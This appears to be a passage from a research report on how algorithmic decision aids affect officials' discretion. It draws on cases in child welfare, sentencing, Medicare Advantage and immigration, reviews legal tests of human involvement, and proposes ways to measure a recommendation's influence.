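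Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 of the judges and found that most had never looked at the recommendation, though an analyst with only the earlier figures might conclude that they had weighed and rejected it. Several did not know where on the form it appeared. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview, unable to believe that the county used such a tool. Only two said they consulted the recommendation regularly, and neither could recall a case where it affected whether they ordered a report.

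Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain why the judges made little use of the risk assessment tool. Most of them liked data, and even the keenest supporters of risk assessment had little use for this tool. The judges had settled habits about ordering background reports. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, which the defendant might spend in jail. The commission had planned to train judges, but the pandemic disrupted the training.

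Public opposition had also changed what the judges saw. An earlier version displayed the person's risk score and how it compared with other people's, but the commission removed both after more than a hundred public statements, most of them hostile. Opponents feared that judges would treat the score as a reason for harsher sentences. The removal left judges with advice but no evidence, so they could not tell whether the same two-word advice meant that a person was unusually safe or unusually dangerous. Over half of the judges said they wanted other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending. A tool that supplied this information might have widened their discretion, whereas this one barely changed it.

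### Changing the answers to change the result

The Pennsylvania judges could ignore their software because nothing depended on it, but caseworkers at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin could not ignore theirs. The state required them to complete a 104-item assessment of each foster child's needs. An algorithm used their answers to recommend mental health services, choose a level of foster home from 1 to 5 and set the foster parents' payment. The assessment's designers had meant it only to help people discuss a child's care.

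*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) is based on eight months at the agency, including observation of 55 meetings and interviews with 20 staff. Eighteen of the 20 complained that the algorithm left them no room for discretion. Caseworkers regained some discretion by changing the answers. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes how new staff learned from experienced ones to raise a payment without attracting attention. The two papers appear to rely largely on the same interviews, so the second adds detail more than independent support.

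Staff repeated the assessment every six months, and payments fell when a child was doing better. Foster parents who had helped a child recover lost income, and some threatened to end the placement. Good foster homes were scarce, and another move could harm the child, so caseworkers exaggerated the child's needs to keep the payment up. They also adjusted answers to match whatever kind of home had space. One child became severely depressed around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. The assessment covered only the previous 30 days, so staff edited the scores ahead of time.

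Suppose a foster family can keep a girl only if it receives $1,500 a month, but the software calculates $1,200 from truthful answers. Her caseworker marks her sleep problems as severe instead of mild, which raises the result to $1,500. The agency's log now shows that the caseworker accepted the software's result, so a researcher who counted overrides would find none. The log also wrongly shows that the girl's health is getting worse, so she may be sent to therapy she does not need.

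Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", the extra labour of making a faulty process serve the family. That fits the caseworker who raises a score to protect a good placement. But supervisors also described foster parents who demanded the rate they had received for a previous child, and caseworkers who gave in. Changing an answer under such pressure is hardly the caseworker's own judgement. The agency's rules allowed neither change, so this is de facto discretion of the kind Evans described, and an auditor could take it away at any time. Unlike the ICE officers whom critics accuse of defying their tool, the Wisconsin staff followed the tool's results but controlled its inputs.

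### Four tools in one agency

The Wisconsin agency used other tools too, and the same staff reacted to them quite differently.

| Tool | What follows from the answers | Views of the 20 staff interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Needs assessment | Services, level of foster home and payment | 18 said it left no room for discretion |
| Trauma framework | A team discussion, with no automatic result | 17 liked how it helped them generate ideas |
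| Sex-trafficking checklist | Compulsory referral above a set number of warning signs | 13 said it raised signs they had not considered; 15 were frustrated by compulsory referral |
| Placement rating | A rating of good, fair or poor | 13 found the categories vague |

The trafficking checklist widened staff's discretion by prompting them to ask about things like money or clothes that a child could not explain, which some experienced workers had never thought of as warning signs. But it also narrowed their discretion, because three milder signs or a single serious one meant that they had to refer the child to a specialist team. One case manager looked after a teenager with a long-term boyfriend, and the checklist led colleagues to ask whether he was exploiting her. The case manager knew the girl and thought a referral was unnecessary. A referral would also have moved the girl to a new case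 manager, ending a working relationship that had taken time to build. The specialists complained that unnecessary referrals left them less time for children who needed their help.

Under the trauma framework, a team scored the child's situation in seven areas, such as relationships and the carers' capacity to cope, and discussed what to do about each. A case manager said that the framework "helps guide my thought process but doesn't tell me what to do". Staff came up with activities a family could do together, whereas before they might have sent everyone to therapy. Managers refused to combine the seven scores into a single number because they expected staff to manipulate any such measure.

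The placement rating suggests that a tool doesn't widen discretion merely because no money or compulsory action depends on it. In 35 of the 40 meetings where staff used the rating, they left it until the end and filled it in as a formality. One worker described a placement that became "good" as soon as the court set a hearing date, although the child might wait three more years for a permanent home. The trauma framework, by contrast, came with training, expert supervision and regular meetings with experienced colleagues. Those meetings might have produced many of the same ideas with just a sheet of paper, and 11 of the 20 staff said that the framework added to an already heavy workload.

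### What counts as sick, and who counts as employed

Officials can also use discretion in how they describe a person to the system, without giving an answer they think is false. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) reports interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial work in the United States, many of them pretrial officers, who prepare the risk assessments that judges see. In Virginia, an officer who disagrees with the software's recommendation can override it by giving the court a written reason. But the officer also judges the facts that go into the assessment. The state's assessment counts people as employed if they work 20 hours a week, and one officer said he did not care whether they had tax documents to prove it. He cared whether work gave structure to a person's week. An officer who insisted on documents could give the same defendant a different score, and neither officer would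 have recorded an override.

*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a similar choice in a Danish job centre. A caseworker was helping an unemployed woman who had used cannabis heavily for years. The law required her to apply for two jobs a week, and drug treatment was not a sufficient reason to exempt her. The caseworker thought the woman would miss either her treatment or her appointments at the job centre, which would lead to a penalty, so the caseworker registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting.

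The entry "sick leave" does not contain that reasoning. Another caseworker who opens the file may take it at face value, and software that learned from past cases would do the same. Flügge and colleagues stress that documentation is shared work, because officials rely on notes by colleagues and outside specialists. What one caseworker chooses to record can therefore narrow or widen what the next can consider. For example, recording that a client is depressed may prevent an unfair penalty.

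Officials themselves can overlook this kind of discretion. At a workshop, about 35 Danish caseworkers were asked whether an algorithm should make or advise on four decisions. On the seemingly simple step of requesting a client's medical records, nine voted to let the algorithm decide, 14 wanted its advice and nobody objected. In later interviews, caseworkers explained that a client might see the request as a sign of distrust, so a good caseworker thinks about when to make it. If an algorithm sent the request automatically, caseworkers would lose that choice, and few people would notice that it had existed.

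The caseworkers also thought advice could strengthen their position. Managers have to approve the cost of medical evidence, and a recommendation from the software might help persuade them. One man wanted a warning if a client had failed to complete nine internships, but said that the system "should not" archive the warning, because he was still the one who decided. He may have had good reason, since an official can later be asked to explain stored advice. Most of the workshop participants did not work in job centres, and they were discussing imaginary software, so their comments are evidence of hopes and fears more than of how officials use decision aids.

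### Deciding who gets a score

Someone also has to decide which cases reach the software. In Virginia, the risk assessment requires an interview in jail. Pretrial officers told Riley that jail staff sometimes never offered the interview, and they suspected that staff reported a refusal to avoid having to arrange it. A defendant who isn't interviewed gets no score, and a public defender said that courts could hold the apparent refusal against the defendant. A guard with no formal role in the bail decision can influence it this way. In Douglas County, the software's schedule had a similar but milder effect. It ran once a day, so some reports that arrived after 5 pm never received a score.

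Officials also make choices further from the individual case. Wisconsin officials decided to tie foster parents' pay to a child's symptoms, and Pennsylvania's commission decided to hide the risk score. Both decisions changed what thousands of later users could do or see, much as Bovens and Zouridis would expect. But front-line staff in Wisconsin recovered part of the discretion they had lost, so discretion moved both upwards and to the moment when someone fills in the form.

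It is uncertain how much the effect on officials' discretion varies between services and countries. Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, reviewed 21 studies and concluded that officials lost the most discretion in employment services and kept the most in policing, but four of the studies were about employment services and only one was about policing. They mention the spread of automated systems in South Korea but include no study from there. Nearly half of their cases come from Sweden and the Netherlands, whose welfare offices may be a poor guide to Korean ones.

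### Watched officials and unnoticed influence

The caseworkers in Douglas County knew about the cameras, and one remarked that researchers were "watching us". Eiermann and colleagues doubt that this changed the workers' behavior much, because they did not know the research questions and chatted freely about their private lives. But the workers could have been relaxed in front of the cameras and still taken more care over their decisions. The tool was also new, and workers who questioned it in the first months may have stopped questioning it, or stopped opening it, a year later.

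Access affects which officials researchers can interview. Pruss approached 86 judges to obtain 15 interviews, and some declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so judges as a whole may have ignored it even more than her sample did. She also discloses that she supports campaigns against such technology, although the commission's own figures are consistent with her main finding. At the Wisconsin agency, most case managers leave within two years, but the researchers deliberately chose experienced staff. Only two of the 20 people they interviewed were case managers, the staff who deal directly with families.

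A more basic weakness of self-reports is that people can report only the influence they notice. Green and Chen's participants and the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed seemed largely unaware of how the software had influenced them. Some officials who told Snow they combined the tool with their own judgement may have deferred to it more than they knew. Professionals also have an obvious reason to prefer that description of their work.

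Recordings do not rely on memory, but they capture only what people say aloud. If a worker sees a score of 19 and silently decides not to argue for closing a report, the transcript will not show that decision. Workers who played the guessing games in Douglas County had learned to expect high scores for families with long histories, and they may have begun to look at new reports in the same way before anyone opened the tool. If so, the software had already influenced their first judgement, but a transcript would record that judgement as their own.

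## Court cases, inquiries and legal tests of human involvement

Officials may say little in front of a researcher about a target their manager has set, or about a colleague who lost her job for ignoring the software. Experiments rarely include such pressures, since a researcher cannot threaten to sack a participant. But a court, a legislature or a freedom-of-information law can make an organisation hand over its training manuals, staff evaluations and forecasts of savings. These records can show the consequences a person faces for departing from the software's advice.

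The records have their own weaknesses. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and the other side writes its reply to win the case. A manual describes how staff should use a tool, which may not be how they actually use it. People sue when they think something has gone wrong, so lawsuits cannot show how common these pressures are.

### Predicted lengths of stay at UnitedHealth

Medicare is the public health insurance programme for older Americans, many of whom receive its benefits through private Medicare Advantage plans. Some patients need nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth sells these plans, and its subsidiary naviHealth reviews whether such stays are still necessary. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long each patient will stay.

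Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care, set targets to keep stays within 1% of their predicted length, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. For the targets and the discipline, the complaint cites an investigation by the health news site STAT. UnitedHealth denies all of the allegations.

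If the targets existed, they could have narrowed discretion severely without changing anyone's formal authority. For one patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, a 1% margin is about four hours, so a manager would presumably apply the target to many patients together. Suppose a care coordinator has 100 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days. The target allows her a total of 1,717 days, 17 more than predicted. Three patients who each need six extra days would take her over the limit unless others went home earlier than predicted. Like the official in the model by Pokharel and colleagues, she could make only a limited number of exceptions, and she could lose her job for exceeding the limit.

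UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. Coordinators who cannot tell whether care is necessary refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The software helps patients and staff plan for discharge and helps coordinators choose the date of the next review, though the coordinators make the final decision.

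Even on this account, the software can influence when staff consider whether a patient should leave. A coordinator might schedule a review for day 15 if the prediction is 17 days, and for day 28 if it is 30. A doctor who never looks at the prediction may therefore receive a case because of it, although an early review is not a denial and the patient may well be ready to go home. A target could also encourage coordinators to refer more patients. So UnitedHealth could be right that only doctors deny care even if staff were under pressure to follow the software, as the plaintiffs allege.

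### Two figures from the complaint and the Senate

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, apparently because they believe that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. But they also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate could be far higher than the error rate. The 0.2% figure also comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

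A Senate inquiry provides stronger evidence of a change. The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a report by a subcommittee's majority staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth took over these reviews in July 2019 and brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the rates cannot show how much of the increase was due to nH Predict.

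UnitedHealth says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, although it reviews stays there too. A researcher would therefore want records from both these hospitals and skilled nursing facilities. If denials rose much more in the nursing facilities, the software would be a more likely cause. The court has refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about policies at the hospitals because it considers them irrelevant to a dispute about nH Predict.

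### What the court has decided so far

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two concern breach of contract and the duty to act in good faith. UnitedHealth wrote in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the court has to decide whether the company did as it wrote. This is narrower than the question of discretion, because the court could find that a doctor signed every denial without finding out how freely the doctors and coordinators could disagree with a prediction.

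The case may still bring the most relevant records to light. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about:

- how nH Predict works, and whether its developers designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and of the medical directors who make recommendations about this care
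- the savings UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth
- the work of its internal AI review board

UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the software's data, rules or source code. Unlike the code, the evaluation and discipline records could show whether employees risked their jobs by departing from a prediction. The order means only that these documents are relevant to the claims. The court did not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions, leaving that question for later in the case.

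The filings up to early September 2026 show no court ruling on the alleged targets. According to the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the parties had not formally agreed on any facts by September 2025. UnitedHealth Group said in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) that neither side had questioned any fact witnesses under oath by August 2026, and it denied the allegations about targets and discipline in the proposed answer attached to the motion. It filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September. Under Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

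### The Home Office and the cost of saying no

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). In a freedom-of-information case before the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the department described the tool as part of a programme of "business rules". Each rule includes or excludes certain conditions and produces a recommendation about which immigration action staff could consider next. The department says this saves staff from searching for the next case, which leaves them more time for casework.

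The campaign group Privacy International obtained information about the tool after a year of requests, as it explains in *Automating the hostile environment*. The immigration-law information service EIN, citing the Guardian's reporting on the disclosed training documents, says that officials must write an explanation and tick boxes about their reasons if they reject a recommendation, but do not have to explain accepting one.

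If this description is accurate, the tool narrows discretion in the sense used here, because disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, though it is unclear how much more. Kentucky's judges could satisfy a similar requirement with two words. Giving a written reason is a greater burden if a supervisor reads it and may overrule the official, as ICE supervisors increasingly did. A training guide is evidence that the box exists, but not of how long officials take to fill it in or how many give up and accept the recommendation.

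The Home Office may have had a sensible purpose in requiring reasons only when officials reject a recommendation. Those reasons can help it find faulty rules, and requiring one for every acceptance would add a lot of paperwork. It could reduce the imbalance by asking for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, so that officials would have to be ready to defend acceptances too.

In August 2025, Privacy International filed its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the data protection regulator. The complaint, which is 94 pages long according to Computer Weekly, also covers a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. The group alleges that migrants "appear" to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. It published redacted versions of the impact assessment and the manuals for caseworkers and managers with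 the complaint, so other people can check some of the evidence.

### Legal tests of whether a person decides

Lawmakers have tried to define how involved a person must be in a decision for it to count as human. They keep revising these rules, so an organisation should check the version in force before relying on them.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Read literally, the word "solely" would let an organisation avoid the restriction by having somebody click "approve". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to banks. The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it in deciding whether to lend.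 Otherwise, the applicant would lose the protection, because the agency could say it had only calculated a number and the bank could say a human had decided.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". This changes the question from whether a person took part to what they did, but the Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined.

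The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the software as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. Article 6(3) exempts some systems used in sensitive fields from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only prepare material for a decision and do not materially influence its outcome. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

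The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Some US states are more specific about what the person must do. Regulations that California's privacy agency completed in 2025 let a business count a person as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Arizona's HB 2175, also from 2025, covers health insurers that deny care as medically unnecessary. A medical director must review each denial individually, using independent medical judgement, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

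### The dispute over Homeland Security's tools

An April 2025 policy from the Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to apply extra safeguards, such as impact assessments and a chance to appeal, to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on a person's rights or safety. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) by Emily Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says that several tools the policy presumes to be high-impact are not, because the department does not fully rely on their output.

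For example, a surveillance tower on the border detects people and sends alerts to agents. DHS says the software only reports that something it was trained to detect is present. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

Froude goes too far when she says that people who have seen an output cannot act independently of it. An output can influence what they do without being a principal basis for it. Otherwise, almost every decision aid would be high-impact. Her point about selection is more convincing. An agent can dismiss an alert as a false alarm, but she cannot review a person the tower failed to detect. IPIC raises the same problem, since an official can reject the case on her screen without learning whom the rules left out.

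The policy's wording also weakens the argument that Froude attributes to DHS. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so the alert can be one even if the agent's own judgement is another. DHS may have other reasons for its classifications that Froude does not give.

### Two hundred approvals a day

An invented case shows how much the tests differ. In a 7.5-hour day, a benefits officer receives 200 recommendations, each to stop one person's disability payments, and approves them all. She has an average of 135 seconds for each, but reading a full file takes ten minutes. To reject a recommendation, she must write a reason, which takes five minutes.

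No single law in the table would cover this officer, since some apply only in particular places or to businesses and insurers. The last column shows how she would probably fare under each test if it did apply.

| Rule | What it asks | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Is the decision solely automated? | Yes, if she routinely approves the advice without considering the case |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Does the design let people understand and override the system? | The software could pass, because she can reject its advice |
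| UK data act | Is there meaningful human involvement? | Doubtful, unless she can show what she considered |
| California's regulations | Does she analyse other relevant information and have authority to change the decision? | She has the authority, but fails if she reads only the recommendation |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Does a medical director review each denial and use independent judgement? | Fails if the recommendation is all she considers |
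| US federal policy | Is the output a principal basis for the decision? | Yes on an ordinary reading, though an agency might argue that her approval makes the decision hers |

SCHUFA strengthens the case against the agency under Article 22, because the officer draws strongly on the recommendation. But the judgment concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so a lawyer would have to argue that it also covers an agency's own software. The AI Act is the easiest test for the agency to pass only if Article 14 is considered alone, because the Act separately requires organisations to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. An officer with 135 seconds per case could say that she lacks support.

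Her speed doesn't prove that she never uses her judgement. She could spend one minute on each of 190 simple cases and 26 minutes on each of the other ten, which also adds up to 7.5 hours. If the simple cases are people who have asked for their payments to stop, one minute may be plenty. The tests that apply to each decision could then have different results for people whose cases she decided on the same day.

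A perfect record of agreement would not prove that she defers, because she may agree with every recommendation after looking at the evidence. This also makes override rates difficult to interpret. But each rejection requires her to spend five minutes writing reasons, which leaves less time for other people's cases. If she rejected ten recommendations, she would spend 50 minutes writing reasons and have an average of two minutes to consider each case. A legal test based only on whether she has the authority to say no would miss this time pressure.

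The agency could give her 20 cases a day, giving her 22.5 minutes for each. She could then read every file and would have a much better chance of passing all the tests of her conduct. The agency would also need ten times as many officers, which might cost more than the software saves. Even then, nobody would know whether she could recognise a bad recommendation.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

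*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular prediction or decision. Canada, for example, requires humans to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems.

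Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, because of this, oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can justify introducing a controversial system by saying that a human will check it, and then blame that human when the system fails. In the invented case, the agency could tell the public that an officer approves every decision to stop payments, and then tell the officer she should have caught the mistake.

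Other evidence suggests the first claim is too broad. The Colorado child-protection teams did at least as well as the score alone, and hotline staff in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. But most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Whether people can correct a tool seems to depend on whether they have relevant information that the software lacks, and time to use it.

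The second claim holds if an agency can satisfy the rules without finding out whether its own staff are good at oversight, even if people oversee well in some settings. None of the tests in the table requires evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, which has two stages. First, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. If it planned to rely on human review, it would need evidence that the review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, the public would have to be able to examine this justification, and the agency could use the tool only after a democratic review had approved the justification. Some tools would fail at the first stage even with a human reviewer, for example because they violate fundamental rights.

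This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the tool instead of the officer who uses it. It would also be demanding, because even the larger Colorado trial, with thousands of children, produced results that were only just statistically significant, and a small agency could hardly do better. If regulators required such evidence, they might keep out useful software while officials continued to make unaided decisions that nobody had tested either.

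Public review can also make a tool less useful. In Pennsylvania, hostile comments led the sentencing commission to hide the risk score from judges. Public approval would give a tool more legitimacy, but someone would still have to test what the approved version did.

### Why keep human review

Green accepts that officials need to respond to individual circumstances, and does not want agencies to abandon human review or leave decisions to algorithms. He cites Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. For example, a benefits officer can notice, or learn by asking, that a claimant missed an appointment because he was in hospital, even if the software has only a field for "did not attend". No test carried out before the tool is introduced could anticipate every such case.

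Human review may also be the only protection while a faulty system is in use. When Allegheny County's software displayed wrong scores for some families, prior approval of the tool would not have helped them, but staff who had their own view of the case could resist some of the errors. If staff were removed because they miss many mistakes, nobody would catch the ones they do notice.

Agencies could concentrate this review on the cases where it is most likely to work. The officer with 200 cases might approve the simple ones quickly and get a protected half hour for each case in which the claimant objects or the records conflict. Appeals can also allow a slower review. In Medicare Advantage, for example, independent organisations can overturn an insurer's denial. But some people are too ill or confused to appeal, so appeals cannot replace review before the decision.

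Reviewers of single cases also need someone to whom they can report recurring errors. An opinion article in FedScoop, *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, argues that a person in the organisation must have the power to suspend the system. An officer who finds a faulty rule can reject one recommendation, but the same rule will produce others, and her colleagues may not notice the error. If she can report the rule to a manager who can switch it off, her judgement in one case can also protect people whose cases she doesn't review.

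## How to measure the effect of one decision aid

To find out whether software is narrowing their staff's discretion, organisations usually look first at the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject, which the software can log automatically. A very low rate can occur because staff agree with the software, have given up disagreeing with it or adjust its inputs, so it does not prove that they do whatever the computer advises.

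### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could accept or override the result. Early statistics suggested that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. The figure is approximate and may not hold for all five years.

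Clerks seem to have accepted many profiling results they did not believe. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work.

Yet some clerks had more influence than the override rate suggests. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes clerks who adjusted a person's profile to what that person wanted. They could have done this without an override, because they entered the answers that produced the score. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, analyses the scoring rules, which the ministry released only after losing a court case. A score above 59 put a person in the third profile, which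 offered almost no help with finding work. Registering mainly for health insurance added 4 points, while registering for job offers added none.

Suppose a woman mentions both reasons, and her other answers add up to 57 points. If the clerk enters health insurance, her total is 61 and she goes into the third profile. If he enters job offers, her total stays at 57 and she goes into the second. He can therefore choose her profile and then accept the computer's result, like the Wisconsin caseworkers who changed their answers to get the payment they wanted.

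A single national rate also hides differences between offices. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the Polish tool, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology affected how caseworkers oversaw it. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer in effect made the decision in many areas, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment.

The Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers leave the risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 study, so it may no longer describe how officers use the system.

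Eticas also writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim. If 100 officers each assess ten cases and together change 50 results, those changes could come from 50 officers changing one result each or from five changing all ten of theirs.

Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their agency to the system. The 95% figure cannot show this, because officers might have chosen the same level themselves in most of those cases. The figure could also overstate their agreement. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says officers can raise the score if they see a higher risk. If they cannot lower it, an officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it unchanged, and her case counts as agreement.

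The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm.

### Two offices with the same override rate

An agency can learn more from override rates if it also knows what its staff judged before they saw the software's recommendations. Suppose two offices use the same software, and each overrides 50 of 1,000 recommendations.

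| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First judgement differed from the advice | 60 | 300 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Share of disagreements in which staff kept their own view | 83% | 17% |

Staff in Office A rarely disagreed with the software, but when they did, they usually kept their own view. Staff in Office B disagreed five times as often and gave way in 250 of the 300 cases where they disagreed. The percentages are based on the assumption that every override reflects the person's initial judgement, but someone may agree with the advice at first and then find a reason to reject it.

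The numbers still don't show that Office B defers too much. Its staff may have weighed the advice in those 250 cases and found it convincing, or they may have been afraid of their supervisor. Staff in Office A may be independent or merely stubborn. The agency needs other measures to tell these explanations apart.

### Five measures

The most direct measure of a recommendation's influence is how much staff's choices change when they see it, with their other information kept the same. The software calculates a recommendation for every case but shows it for only a random subset, while staff see the score for every case.

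- effect of the recommendation = agreement when staff see it − agreement when it is hidden

If decisions match the recommendation 78% of the time when staff see it and 70% when they don't, the effect is 8 percentage points. The agency should also calculate the effect separately for each recommended action, because extra investigations and extra closures can cancel out. The 5.6-point effect in Dane County is a slightly different measure, because the judge received the scores and the recommendation together.

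The share of disagreements kept is the figure that separated Office A from Office B.

- share kept = disagreements in which the final decision matches the first judgement ÷ all disagreements between the first judgement and the advice

A third measure is whether staff reject the right recommendations.

- override gap = override rate on wrong advice − override rate on right advice

Suppose 100 of an office's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If staff reject 40 of those and 10 of the 900 correct ones, the gap is 40% minus about 1%, or 39 points. If they reject 5 wrong recommendations and 45 correct ones, they override 5% of each and the gap is zero, as it would be if they chose their overrides at random. The overall override rate is 5% either way. (The two rates in the gap are a hit rate and a false alarm rate, so signal detection theory applies to them too.)

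The gap can be large even if staff never noticed the errors, because people who hadn't looked at the advice would also disagree with it more often when it was wrong, as in Allegheny County. The agency should therefore calculate the same gap for cases in which the recommendation was hidden. Suppose that in those cases staff depart from 70% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones, a gap of 60 points. Seeing the advice then reduces the gap to 39 points, so staff have become worse at resisting its errors. But if each case has only two options, they also make 70 mistakes per 1,000 cases instead of 120.

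| Mistakes per 1,000 cases | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide as the wrong advice would | 30 | 60 |
| Staff depart from correct advice | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 70 |

Reviewers need several measures to capture the range of evidence and options that staff consider. They can list the relevant facts in each file, then count how many of them appear in the official's reasons and how many options she mentions. They should also count the different facts and options across the whole office, since each person may consider more while the office considers fewer. Discussion notes and records of which documents staff opened can also help, though staff may open a document without reading it.

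The last measure is how much decisions vary when different people receive the same case. For a choice between two actions, a simple version is the chance that two people decide differently.

- spread = pairs of people who disagree ÷ all pairs

Ten people form 45 pairs. If six would investigate a report and four would close it, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, a spread of 53%. If nine would investigate after seeing a recommendation, only nine pairs disagree and the spread falls to 20%. Families may get more consistent treatment, but the nine could all be making the same mistake. Since an agency normally decides a real case only once, it has to measure the spread with copies of old files.

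### Running the evaluation

Suppose the child-protection agency from the earlier example wants to know what happens when its software adds the word "investigate" to scores of 12 or more. Before it starts, it should write down which measure matters most, which reports it will include and how long it will follow the children. Otherwise it may be tempted to choose whichever analysis gives the best result.

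The agency then assigns families at random to two equal groups. Screeners see the score for every family, but the recommendation for only one group. A family should stay in its group if someone reports it again. Otherwise many families would receive both treatments, as happened in Douglas County.

In a random subset of each group, the screener reads the report and the score, then records a first judgement of what she would do before she finds out whether the software will display a recommendation. She sees the score first because the agency is testing only the recommendation. To test the score as well, the agency would need to ask some screeners for a judgement before they saw the score or the recommendation.

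| | Recommendation displayed | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No first judgement requested | What staff decide in normal use | What staff decide with the score alone |
| First judgement requested | How often staff keep their own view | How often staff change their minds without advice |

Some people change their minds simply because they have a second chance to decide. Without the bottom right group, which is easy to overlook, the agency would attribute those changes to the recommendation.

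Screeners who see the software's advice for half of their cases will soon work out that the threshold is 12, so they will know what it would recommend for a score of 14 even when the advice is hidden. The comparison then measures the effect of displaying the advice, which may be smaller than the full effect of having a recommendation. The agency could avoid this by giving some screeners recommendations in all of their cases and others in none, although this design would need many more cases.

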